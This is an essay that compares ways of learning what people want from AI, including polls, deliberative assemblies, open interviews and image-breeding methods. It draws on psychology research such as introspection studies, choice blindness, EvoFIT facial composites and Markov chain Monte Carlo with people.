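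Participants then explained their choices and voted on one another's explanations. Some who chose jobs wrote that work gave them purpose, and one such statement drew 60 per cent agreement. Others thought that a guaranteed income would make people idle. In Indonesia, 75 per cent of participants agreed that it would breed "laziness, corruption, and decadence", compared with only 10 per cent of Buddhist participants. A poll would have counted both groups together in the 52 per cent who chose jobs. But a government that wanted to protect people's sense of purpose might support volunteering or education as well as jobs, which wouldn't satisfy somebody who mainly objects to idleness.

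The participants were not typical of the world's population. All had reliable internet access, and 67 per cent were under 35.

### Where polls and discussions go wrong

Some respondents seem to make up an answer on the spot. In Pew's February survey, only 48 per cent said they had heard or read a lot about AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten people thought first of chatbots, while 8 per cent thought of robots and science fiction. Someone picturing *The Terminator* and someone picturing a homework helper may both say that AI is advancing too quickly, but they mean very different things by AI.

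The two polls on pace suggest that people without a view can end up counted under "about right" or "too slow". In Pew's poll, 16 per cent were not sure, while the three answers about pace in the AP-NORC poll add up to 99 per cent. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was nearly the same in both polls, but "about right" and "too slow" together got 35 per cent in the AP-NORC poll and 21 per cent in Pew's. That 14-point difference is close to the share who told Pew they weren't sure, but the polls were seven months apart and worded differently, so this isn't proof.

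Opinions may also shift as people learn. Nelson argues in Issues in Science and Technology that views of a new technology can change rapidly while the values behind them stay fairly steady, and that a poll records views at only one moment in that process. Members of the Swiss assembly became more favourable to AI over its four days. The organising centre also supplied the main expert speaker, which might explain some of the shift, although participants rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

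The wording of a survey question can reverse the result. In the eighth Global Dialogue, 57 per cent wanted free public services for their community if AI automates many jobs, and only 10 per cent wanted cash. When asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67 per cent wanted cash sent straight to people and only 9 per cent wanted government grants or better services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to deliver them, and 56 per cent said they distrusted their government. Participants may also have reacted to the change from their own community to a distant global fund.

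Smaller changes to the question matter too. YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats, 66 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly, so the figure for all adults was below the 71 per cent recorded for a similar question three weeks earlier. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 5 points, compared with 22 in the AP-NORC poll four months later. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51 per cent thought AI was moving faster than they had expected, but a person can be surprised by AI's speed and pleased with it.

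Survey writers decide which options people can choose from. The AI company Anthropic (2026) had 51,993 Americans pick their three main hopes for AI from a list of 17 and rate their worry about 20 harms. Curing diseases was the most common hope (48 per cent) and job loss the most common worry (64 per cent). In the Swiss survey, 59 per cent were worried about job losses, but this ranked only fifth of six concerns. Americans may care more about jobs than the Swiss do, but the lists also differed, and Anthropic counted anybody who was at least "somewhat worried", while EPFL counted only those who were very or extremely concerned.

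Image breeding has the same problem, and the options a generator produces are harder to inspect than a list of 17 hopes, which anyone can read and criticise.

In a discussion, people who speak easily have an advantage. The organisers in Switzerland ran an exercise about unequal speaking time on the second morning. Participants later rated respect in the discussions at 10.1 out of 11, but the organisers published no record of who spoke for how long, and quieter members may give a high mark for respect even when others did most of the talking. The evidence of unequal influence is better for the recruitment stage, before anyone spoke. Among the people willing to attend, 49.2 per cent had a university-level education, against 44.0 per cent of all survey respondents, and people on the political right were less willing to come. The weighted lottery brought the share of graduates down to 37.5 per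 cent, but it could not include the roughly 90 per cent of people who never answered the letter.

### Could better questions do the job?

A sceptic could accept all these faults and still see no need for pictures, because researchers already have remedies that use words.

One way to learn what people want from AI is to ask open questions and then follow up. In December 2025 Anthropic invited users of its chatbot Claude to be interviewed by a version of the same chatbot, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the interviewer asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and then what that would make possible. Many who first mentioned productivity turned out to want a better life outside work. Automating e-mails, for example, was a way to have more time with family, and a worker in Colombia recalled that AI had let them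 "cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks". Overall, 11 per cent mainly wanted time for family, friends and leisure.

This is very close to "Home by five", and getting it took one more question instead of ten rounds of images. A city could do the same on the tablet in the library. The study is limited because it covered only people who already used Claude, and Claude also sorted the answers into categories. Still, many people expressed such wishes when asked, which counts against arguing for image breeding on the grounds that they can't.

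Open questions can still steer people. *Focus Poll* (2026), by the political consultancy Slingshot Strategies, let respondents answer in their own words, but one question first quoted an AI executive's warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, then asked how this made them feel about AI. The dominant feeling was fear. Some people also give vague answers even when they can say whatever they like. One participant in Moreira and colleagues' study hoped for AI "doing positive things for mankind". The researchers attribute such answers to a lack of knowledge about what AI can do. If they are right, these people need information, and a picture would only hide their lack of knowledge behind convincing detail. But a picture might help someone who has a clearer wish than she can express.

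People endorse every value on a list, so trade-off tasks make them give something up. Moreira and colleagues' pairs did this, as did the choice between jobs and income. A city could ask residents whether they would accept a two-week longer wait for a hospital appointment if a doctor rather than software decided who goes first. By varying the wait, it could estimate how much residents value human control, which would be very hard to infer from a picture of a clinic. The designer still has to know which trade-off to ask about, so it makes sense to collect open answers first.

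Good facilitation can reduce the advantage of confident speakers. In CIMULACT, everyone wrote down their own vision of the future before their table agreed on shared ones, and the room voted in silence. On Polis, a shy person's statement goes to the vote on the same terms as anyone else's. Breeding images alone at a tablet also prevents louder people from dominating, but it has no advantage over filling in a form in this respect.

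All these remedies depend on what people can say about themselves in interviews, questionnaires or groups, so they may fail where people misreport their own reasons. Psychologists have documented this problem, and some have tried to get around it with picture-based questionnaires.

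## Do pictures draw out anything that words do not?

The case for asking with pictures starts from evidence that people are often wrong about the reasons for their choices. Much of this evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and almost everybody denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

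In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When they later had to name a detergent, they were more likely to say "Tide". Eight such cues doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent on average. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

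People also named influences that had no effect. Another 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns, and some got a version without the description of the messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, yet 86 per cent of those who read it said it added to the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause such choices, not by observing what happened in their minds. People are therefore right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, but add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'.

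These experiments show that something people don't mention can affect their choices, but not that they value it. An item's place on a table and a memorised word are accidents of the situation, and a method that records choices will also record their effects. Someone who trusted the shoppers' choices over their explanations would wrongly conclude that people value stockings being on the right.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that the stocking study in *Telling More Than We Can Know* tests knowledge of the wrong thing. Introspection is supposed to give people access to the process of deciding, but the researchers asked about the psychological causes behind it. On this view, a shopper might know that she felt each pair in turn and settled on the last, without knowing why last pairs attract people.

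### When people do know their reasons

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that people can know a good deal about their own choices. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices.

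The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. The 147 decision scientists who tried to predict the result for homes guessed 0.44 on average. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them.

The researchers also paid other people to work out a participant's weights from that participant's choices. Their estimates had average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. So asking people what mattered to them was more informative than having an outsider study their choices, even though the outsider had 100 choices and a list of the attributes. An official looking through the resident's ten rounds of picks has far fewer choices to study and no list of attributes.

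But every attribute in these studies had a name, and participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. This may be why they did so much better than the shoppers with the stockings. Privacy, human control and job security also have names, and a person who cares about them can probably say so. Pictures seem more likely to help with concerns that nobody has named, and Morris and colleagues did not test that.

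### Explaining a choice can change it

Explaining a preference, even accurately, could do harm if it changed the preference. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) tested this in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* with 43 women at the University of Virginia and five posters. Two posters showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, including one of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. All then rated the posters and privately chose one to take home.

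Of the 21 women who had not given reasons, 20 took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. A few weeks later, the researchers telephoned the women and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied. They averaged −0.26 on a combined score with an overall average of about zero, while the others averaged +0.26.

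The women's written reasons suggest an explanation. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking a humorous poster as for disliking it (1.95 against 0.92), but the difference was smaller for the paintings (1.59 against 1.20). A joke is easier to praise in words than Monet's water lilies. The women's ratings then closely followed the reasons they had given. Wilson and colleagues think that once those reasons faded, the women went back to seeing the posters as they had before and felt some regret.

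*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reports an earlier experiment with a similar result. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who only rated the jams. People can reasonably disagree with experts about jam, so the poster study, which let people judge their own choices, is the better test.

It is also some of the best evidence that people can like things for reasons they have trouble stating. But only eight of the women who gave reasons took a humorous poster, and the evidence that they regretted switching comes from only the six whom the researchers reached afterwards. The women who gave reasons and still took a painting also seem to have been less satisfied than those who took one without giving reasons. The effect was strongest among women who had taken few art courses.

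The study doesn't show that pictures work better than words. The women in the comparison group rated the posters on an ordinary nine-point scale, and their ratings matched the posters they took home. Having to give reasons caused the problem. Wilson and colleagues cite other research in which people who focused on their feelings without explaining them did not change their attitudes in this way. A survey could therefore ask how people feel about a proposal without asking why.

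Choosing a poster is also a matter of taste, which people don't have to justify to the public. Suppose a resident dislikes the idea of software deciding who sees a doctor first, tries to explain why, and finds that her objection is really to long waits. Her view has changed because she gave reasons, and a city might well prefer the new view. Wilson and colleagues themselves think it could be useful for people to examine the reasons behind a racial prejudice. If people arrive at public values through deliberation, as Bozeman holds, a preference that disappears as soon as someone explains it is unlikely to be a public value.

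### Defending answers they never gave

Some experiments ask people to explain choices they did not make. In the first study of "choice blindness", published in 2005, participants looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Participants pointed out only 13 per cent of the swaps, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025).

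In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried a similar trick with moral and political opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general moral principles, and the others rated statements on issues in the Swedish news, such as prostitution, illegal immigration and the conflict between Israel and Hamas. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them.

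Participants corrected only 47 per cent of the reversals, counting those they claimed to have noticed when the researchers asked afterwards. 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one of two reversals, and 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of their original answer. The average uncorrected reversal moved the answer by 4.4 points on the scale, so these were not mild opinions. Even when people had chosen 1 or 9, they let 31 per cent of the reversals pass. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals.

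This seems to count against surveys, but it also gives little support to the argument for hidden values. If participants had firm values that they could not put into words, a reversed answer should have felt wrong to them. Hall and colleagues make almost the same point against theories that moral judgement comes from gut feeling.

More recent work suggests that many participants do notice and keep quiet. Grassi and colleagues had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a screen, and swapped the chosen picture in eight of 30 trials. Participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. Including the swaps they correctly picked out afterwards brought the figure to 92 per cent. Their pupils widened even after swaps they did not mention, which suggests that those swaps surprised them too.

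In a second experiment, 23 people saw black-and-white faces and mentioned 72 per cent of the swaps, either at the time or later. They were much worse at remembering which faces had changed, so the kind of picture matters.

The results from the park still count, since Hall and colleagues also questioned participants afterwards, and a photograph may be easier to recognise than a sentence with one word changed. But the photograph experiment shows that someone can defend a choice without believing that she made it. Ten people never objected during it, and nine of them said they had taken the false outcomes for part of the experiment. Eight said they had given reasons for choosing the swapped pictures. A resident who breeds images might not object either. If the next nine pictures look nothing like what she wanted, she may assume that the program is meant to work that way and pick two anyway,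 and her record would not show that she was dissatisfied.

### Preferences made on the spot

Hall and colleagues leave open whether their participants already had opinions before the survey or formed them during it. Fischhoff and colleagues' view that people construct specific preferences from more basic values makes the second quite likely, for pictures as much as for words.

Wilson and colleagues' poster study, reprinted as a chapter in the book *The Construction of Preference*, fits both accounts. The women may have had a settled liking for Monet that writing reasons obscured. Or both groups may have formed their preferences during the study, one by looking at the posters and the other by looking and writing. The preference formed by looking alone may have lasted better because living with a poster mostly means looking at it.

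If the second account is right, a method should work best when it resembles the situation where the preference will matter. Picking images is somewhat like looking at a street, so it may be a fair way to learn which street people would enjoy walking down. But it is very unlike waiting for an operation or appealing a decision made by software.

Choosing may also create a preference. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that when people in earlier swap experiments were told they had chosen an option they had actually rejected, they came to like it more within seconds. Every round of image breeding could likewise increase people's liking for the images they pick.

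Such preferences can look firm. Schilbach (2020), in the MIT lecture *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, covers the stocking problem together with "coherent arbitrariness", a finding that Ariely and colleagues published in 2003. They found that the first value people put on something can depend on an irrelevant number, while their later valuations follow sensibly from the first. A breeding session could work the same way. Suppose the resident taps an evening street in the first round for no particular reason, then keeps choosing the pictures that go best with it. Her ten rounds would be as consistent as those of someone who had always wanted quiet streets.

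An unstated preference can be an old value, a passing mood or an effect of the last three screens of pictures, so it would be a mistake to treat it as truer because nobody had stated it. A city would learn more from checking whether the preference comes back on another day, with a different starting set of pictures, than from knowing how hard it was to put into words.

### The same choice in two formats

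To compare pictures and words fairly, researchers need to give people the same options in both forms. Bateman, Day, Jones and Jude did this in 2009 in *Reducing Gain–Loss Asymmetry*, a choice experiment on changes in land use. In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, usually including a price, and researchers use the choices to work out how much people value each feature. Some participants saw the land described with numbers, while others saw it in virtual reality.

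People typically want much more money to give something up than they would pay to gain it. Virtual reality reduced this gap. The researchers think it made the options easier to judge, so people made fewer errors and relied less on a general dislike of losses. Helping people understand the options is a real advantage of pictures. But the researchers had already decided which features of the land would vary, so the images weren't meant to uncover a value that nobody had thought of.

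The advantage may also be smaller for AI than for land. A marsh looks different from a wheat field, but a clinic whose software is wrong one time in a thousand looks the same as one whose software is wrong one time in ten. Without a sign or caption, a picture also doesn't show whether people have a right to appeal, who owns the data, or who is liable for a mistake.

People who survey opinion on streets and landscapes have long known that a blue sky, some greenery or a few people in a picture can change how respondents rate the plan. If one proposal has a sunny photograph and the other a grey one, respondents are partly rating the weather. The usual precaution is to edit a single photograph so that only the plan changes, but image breeding can change the sky, trees and people along with whatever the city wanted to ask about.

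### Photographs as a way into conversation

In photo elicitation, researchers interview people about photographs that either the researcher or the participant has supplied. They treat what people say, rather than the pictures, as the answers. *Augmenting Photo Elicitation Methods* (Figoli, Arzberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2012 comparison by Pommeranz and colleagues between this approach and others such as the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents read short descriptions of various people and say how similar they are to each.

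Participants' own photographs drew out values that were more descriptive and tied to particular situations. But without giving participants more guidance, it was hard to learn how they traded one value off against another, or how the values affected their behaviour. Officials most need to know about trade-offs, because most people already endorse the familiar values about AI when asked. It is also hard to tell how much of the advantage came from the photographs and how much from the method around them, since somebody who takes photographs and then talks about them has more time to think, and more chances to give detail, than somebody who ticks boxes.

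Generated images can start such conversations too. In *Kaleidoscope Gallery*, Issak, Narayan and colleagues (2025) used the image generator DALL-E 3 to make 20 pictures of five families of ethical theory, then showed them to ten ethics experts. A tree in one picture led an expert to compare moral growth to pruning. But the experts knew which theory each group of pictures stood for, and all of them had already explained their views on ethics in an earlier interview. The study had no comparison group that discussed the same theories without pictures, so we can't tell whether the tree prompted a new thought or illustrated one the expert already had.

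### Six definitions of well-being

Figoli and colleagues came closer to the session in the library, because their participants went through several rounds of images. They worked with six PhD students from their own professional network, for about 20 minutes each:

1. The student defined well-being and reduced the definition to three keywords.
2. The researcher put the keywords into a fixed prompt for the image generator Midjourney, which returned four images.
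3. The student described the images, connected them to memories and feelings, and chose three new keywords.
4. After three rounds, the student looked at all twelve images and defined well-being again.

All six definitions changed. The researchers list the main elements of each, roughly as follows:

| Student | First definition | Final definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personal, physical, emotional, promoting, spiritual | Connecting, journey, self |
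| 2 | Feeling well in mind and body | Connection (nature, community, freedom) |
| 3 | Happiness, no stress, time | Freedom, openness, calm |
| 4 | Body, mind, energy, activity | Capability, environment, ties to other people |
| 5 | Health, mind, body | Reflection, mind, state, position |
| 6 | Time, agency, body | Freedom, agency, isolation, beauty |

The researchers counted five of the six students as first defining well-being in physical and mental terms, and by the end each had their own definition. They think the images helped because some brought back memories, some let students imagine an ideal life, and some looked wrong, which prompted students to say what was missing. Image breeding would lose most of that last benefit, because people can only skip an image that looks wrong, without saying what is missing.

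The images also gave student and researcher something to point at. One student, who thought of well-being as moving from one state to another, saw fading, broken colours in a picture and spoke of "slowly disintegrating". The researcher could see the same colours and understood the metaphor better.

It is much less clear whether the images revealed these views or suggested them. The second student began with feeling at home in body and mind, and ended with a system of people, living beings and the natural environment that was "not about one person". "Connection" was one of this student's first three keywords, chosen before any image had appeared, so part of the final view was there from the start. "Nature" joined the keywords only in the third round, after eight images. The generator then drew wild nature because the student had asked for it, and nature became one of the two central elements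 of the final definition. The student may have cared about nature all along and needed a few pictures to remember it, or may have got the idea from them.

The fixed part of the prompt could also have pushed the images toward nature and openness. It specified a "poetic scene" in an expressionist style and ruled out close-ups, which the researchers say encourages wide compositions. Wide, poetic scenes often contain landscapes, and three of the six students ended with nature, the environment or openness. With so few people, this could easily be a coincidence.

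Figoli and colleagues conclude that the images helped participants express their view of well-being more clearly but did not fundamentally change it. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that some students replaced elements of their first definition altogether. They acknowledge that the process may have steered people towards associations that were not their own, and that they had no control group. People might also give a fuller definition the second time because they have spent 20 minutes talking about the subject with an attentive interviewer.

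Two more groups would help to separate these explanations. One could have the same conversation with keywords but no images, and the other could see images made from a stranger's keywords. If definitions changed just as much without images, the images added little. If people who saw forests made from a stranger's keywords began to define well-being as closeness to nature, they were taking their answers from the images.

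## Has picking images ever measured what is in someone's mind?

Figoli and colleagues could not check whether their images had revealed the students' views or supplied them, because well-being has no correct definition. Other researchers have used people's choices to adjust lighting, hearing aids and pictures of faces. In some of these tasks they could compare the result with something outside the session.

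### Working back from the result

Takagi (2008) thinks a researcher may be able to work back from a bred result to the judgement that shaped it. *New Types of IEC Applications and Latest Research on Reducing User Fatigue* compares this to reverse engineering, which means working out a product's design by studying the finished product. If a woman breeds the lighting of a room until it looks happy to her, a researcher may be able to learn from that lighting what she finds happy.

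But an engineer who takes a radio apart already knows what each kind of part does. A bred image also depends on the generator, the starting set, the random mutations and when the person chose to stop. Scores are imprecise too. Pei and Takagi (2018), in *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, point out that people rate each image against the others on the screen, on a scale with only five or seven levels. The same image can therefore get a lower score when it appears alongside better ones.

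In *Interactive Evolutionary Computation for Analyzing Human Awareness Mechanisms* (2012), Takagi gives the example of someone who likes a pot at first sight and realises only later that she likes the balance of its colour and shape. He proposes training a computer model to predict a person's ratings, then searching the model for a few hidden variables that explain them. In *Interactive Evolutionary Computation for Analyzing Human Characteristics* (2013), he returns to the pot and gives its proportions and the curve of its pattern as the variables. For the resident in the library, they might be the number of people in a picture or the absence of screens, and she could say whether these were what she had been looking for. This would be very useful to a city if it worked, but Takagi offered it as an idea for future research, and ten rounds of picks would give a model very little to learn from.

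### Happy and sad lighting

Some therapists felt that patients with schizophrenia showed a narrower range of emotion in their faces than other people. Takagi knew of no way to measure that range, so he tried using lighting.

Three people with schizophrenia and five mentally healthy students each bred a happy and a sad version of a computer-generated scene. The genes set each light's position, type and brightness, and whether it was on. In each round, the person scored nine versions on a five-level scale. Afterwards, 33 judges compared every pair of happy scenes and every pair of sad ones. The researchers used these comparisons to place each scene on a happy or a sad scale, then combined each person's two scores to get their emotional range.

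Takagi, Takahashi and Aoki (2004) reported that the patients' range was significantly narrower than the students' (p < 0.01), meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a hundred times. That figure can't apply to patients and students in general. When Takagi ranked the eight people from widest range to narrowest, the three patients came fourth, sixth and eighth. Of the 56 ways to place three people among eight, seven put them at least this low on average, so chance would produce such a ranking one time in eight. Even if the patients had taken the bottom three places, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in 56, or 1.8 per cent, which is still above the reported 1 per cent.

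The 1 per cent figure seems to describe how consistently the judges told these eight people's scenes apart. With 330 judges instead of 33, we could be more certain that one patient's scene looked less happy than one student's, but we still wouldn't know any more about other patients.

The scores also suggest a difficulty more specific than a narrow emotional range. The three patients and one student made the four happy scenes that looked least happy, but two of the patients made sad scenes that were among the saddest. Pei and Takagi therefore say that the patients had particular difficulty with happy lighting. Medication, tiredness or less practice with computers could also explain that difficulty, and the researchers had no separate measure of emotional range to check the scores against. Takagi and colleagues thought it too early to say that they had solved a problem in psychiatry.

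So the study provides very little evidence about schizophrenia. It does show that a few people could breed scenes whose mood strangers could compare, something a city would need. But the researchers had told everyone which two moods to aim for, and the judges knew which mood to look for.

### Sounds that only the wearer hears

Hearing aids suit Takagi's argument better, because only the wearer knows how the aid sounds. Fitters normally adjust hearing aids with pure tones and narrow bands of noise. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation-Based Hearing Aid Fitting* (Takagi and Ohsaki, 2007) describes a method, tested on a hearing-aid simulator, in which the computer breeds the settings from the wearer's own judgements and the wearer can listen to everyday sounds.

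Settings bred with speech differed from those bred with tones, noise or music. But changing the speaker barely changed the settings, with or without background noise. According to Takagi, nobody had known that the best settings depend on the kind of sound used for fitting. The similarity between speakers suggests that the judgements did not mainly reflect chance features of the session, since those should have made the settings differ between speakers too.

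It is less clear how much better the bred settings are. Takagi describes them as almost equal to a top fitter's. *IECフィッティングの実用性の評価* (Ohsaki, Sakamoto and Takagi, 2001) reports a trial with a commercial hearing aid in which three of five hearing-impaired people chose the one fitted by interactive evolution. If each person had chosen by tossing a coin, three or more would have picked it half the time.

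A more surprising result comes from cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve through several electric channels. A French team bred settings that used only three or four of the 15 channels, with narrow intensity ranges. Word recognition was above 90 per cent, compared with around 50 per cent for conventional fitting. Fitters had assumed that more channels and wider ranges would help people hear better, so an expert following the usual rules would never have chosen these settings. The word test measures whether the settings work, regardless of how anybody feels about them.

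A wearer who breeds settings while listening to speech may find them wrong for music at a concert. A city should worry about the same problem, because a resident who breeds pictures of streets may want something quite different in a hospital. The wearer can at least hear the result straight away, but the resident can't spend a week in the future she has chosen and then come back to correct it.

### Faces that witnesses remember

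Police work provides the best evidence that picking can succeed where description fails. A witness may recognise a stranger's face at once but be unable to describe his nose. With the usual "feature systems", the witness describes the face and then chooses eyes, noses and mouths from a library of parts, or else an artist draws the face from the description.

*EvoFIT* (Frowd, Hancock and Carson, 2004) let witnesses breed whole faces. Each face's genes were numbers derived from 72 photographs of young white men, so changing one could affect the entire face. One group of genes set the face's shape and another its shading. The witness typically picked about six of 18 faces and chose the best, which got twice as many chances to breed as the others picked.

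Researchers test the finished picture, or composite, by showing it to people who know the man and asking who he is. If they often name him correctly, the picture must contain information from the witness's memory. This comes close to the strict test of validity that Borsboom and colleagues propose, because different remembered faces have to cause recognisably different composites.

EvoFIT did badly at first. Volunteers studied a photograph of a celebrity for a minute and then made a composite from memory. Other people named about 10 per cent of the bred faces correctly, compared with 17 per cent of those made with E-FIT, a feature system. The celebrities' average age was 47, but people who saw the bred faces guessed about 32. The genes came only from young men, so even a witness who remembered a middle-aged face perfectly could not breed it. Frowd and colleagues think this explains the poor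 result. When the researchers switched to younger celebrities and let the makers look at the photograph while they worked, naming rose to 25 per cent.

Makers were also poor judges of their own success. Their estimates of how much a bred face resembled the celebrity correlated at only 0.26 with how often others named it, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 30 faces. If a resident says her final picture is just what she meant, that doesn't show that other people will see the same thing in it.

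Later versions worked much better. *A Decade of Evolving Composite Techniques* (Frowd, Erickson and colleagues, 2015) combined 23 studies, with 432 people who made composites, 637 who tried to name them and 6,464 naming responses. The table shows the percentage of composites that people named correctly.

| System | Estimate from all studies | Individual studies, one- or two-day delay, standard interview | Only direct comparison |
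|---|---|---|---|
| EvoFIT | 56.0 | 17.6 to 45.9 | 21.6 |
| Feature systems | 14.7 | 0.0 to 11.3 | 4.1 |
| Artist's sketch | 21.7 | 6.9 to 15.8 | – |

The estimate of 56.0 per cent is probably too high for normal police work. It is higher than the result of any EvoFIT study in which people waited a day or more, even with the best interview, because it also covers shorter delays. Only one study compared EvoFIT directly with a feature system. The first author developed EvoFIT, and all the data came from four British universities. Still, EvoFIT did much better than feature systems in every set of studies with a realistic delay.

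Breeding alone can't explain the whole advantage. In the only suitable study of EFIT-V, another system for breeding faces, people named 20.3 per cent of the composites after a short delay, while feature systems averaged 26.6 per cent under similar conditions. EvoFIT probably did better partly because its developers had changed what witnesses could see. People looking at a stranger pay a lot of attention to hair, but people who know the man recognise him mainly by his eyes, nose and mouth. The estimated naming rate was 50.1 per cent when the hair was hidden until late in the process, compared with 29.0 per cent when it was only blurred. A city can't make a similar correction unless it knows which parts of a street scene matter to the people making the images and which matter to the people reading them.

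Better questions also helped. In the "holistic" interview, the witness first describes the face, then thinks silently about the person's character for a minute and makes seven judgements about the whole face, such as how honest it looks. In one study this raised the naming rate for a feature system, which does not breed images, from 8.6 to 41.2 per cent. If a city compared bred images with a hastily written questionnaire, the images could easily seem better only because the questionnaire was poor.

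People who look at the finished images also make mistakes. In one of the most successful EvoFIT studies, people gave the right name for 45.9 per cent of composites, a wrong name for about 22 per cent and no name for the rest. The police can check a wrong name against other evidence, such as an alibi, but officials have no comparable evidence to show that they have misread a picture of the future.

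Police have also used EvoFIT with real witnesses. Frowd, Hancock and colleagues (2010), in *Giving Crime the 'evo'*, report on three audits in which the composites led to an arrest in 23.4 per cent of cases, close to the 24.5 per cent correct naming in the laboratory. The two figures measure different things, because an arrested person may be innocent and a correct name may not lead to an arrest. Still, they suggest that the system helped real witnesses as well as volunteers.

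### Choices as steps in a sampler

A witness needs one good likeness, but a psychologist may want to know the full range of faces that someone would call happy. Psychologists have developed methods for this that resemble image breeding but include a mathematical account of what the choices mean.

One of them is Markov chain Monte Carlo with People (MCMCP). Markov chain Monte Carlo is a standard way for a computer to draw samples from a probability distribution that is too complicated to calculate in full. It moves from one possibility to another by following a rule, so that in the long run it visits each possibility as often as its probability requires. In MCMCP, a person's choices replace the rule:

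1. The computer shows a starting image and a randomly altered version of it.
2. The person chooses the one that better fits a description, such as "a happy face".
3. The chosen image becomes the current one.
4. The computer alters it again, and the process repeats.

Suppose the current image has probability *p* under the person's idea of a happy face, and the new one has probability *q*. The method requires her to choose the new image with probability *q* / (*p* + *q*). If a broad smile is three times as typical of her idea as a slight one, she should choose the broad smile three times out of four.

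A case with only these two faces shows why this works. Over a long run, the chain should spend a quarter of its time on the slight smile and three quarters on the broad one. From the slight smile, she moves to the broad one three times out of four, so these moves make up ¼ × ¾ = 3/16 of all steps. From the broad smile, she moves back one time in four, so these moves make up ¾ × ¼ = 3/16 of all steps. The moves in both directions balance, so the shares stay at a quarter and three quarters.

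Image breeding offers no such guarantee. If a resident is equally attracted to a quiet street and a clinic full of helpful robots, a long MCMCP chain should visit both about equally often. A breeding session may settle on whichever appeared first, and the final image would not show that she liked the other just as much.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that a real person may not meet. Someone who always picked the broader smile would break the rule, because the chain would never return to a narrower one. In *Gibbs Sampling with People*, Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) get around this by assuming that people pick whatever seems best at the moment, but with random variation in their judgement. The chain also needs many steps, since each choice between two images supplies at most one bit of information.

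*Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) compared repeated choices with direct questions, using the language model GPT-4 in place of a person. The study either asked GPT-4 for the colour code of an object, such as a lemon, or had it choose repeatedly between two colours. For four of the six objects, the repeated choices gave a range of colours closer to the one people produce than any other method did. The direct question was best only for strawberries. Even the best results overlapped little with the human ones, and each chain of choices was 500 long. The experiment measured how closely GPT-4 matched people, which isn't the same as measuring what GPT-4 itself represents.

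### One slider at a time

Gibbs Sampling with People, which Harrison and colleagues introduced, gets more information from each response. The person moves a slider that changes one dimension of the image, such as the lightness of a colour, and stops where the image best fits the description. The next slider changes another dimension while the first stays fixed. After the last dimension, the process returns to the first.

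For each slider, the method assumes that the probability of stopping at position *i* is

*p*(*i*) = e^(γℓᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(γℓⱼ)

Here ℓᵢ is how well position *i* suits the person, e is about 2.718, and the sum in the denominator covers all positions on the slider. γ describes how consistent the person is. If three positions have values of 0, 1 and 2 and γ is 1, she stops at them with probabilities of about 9, 24 and 67 per cent. If γ is 3, she stops at the best position with a probability of about 95 per cent. With only two positions and γ equal to 1, the formula becomes the MCMCP rule if ℓ is the logarithm of an image's probability.

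Harrison and colleagues first tried both methods on colours for eight words, including "lavender" and "sunset". New participants then rated how well the colours fitted the words. The sliders produced good colours faster than the two-way choices did, and averaging ten people's responses at each step improved them further.

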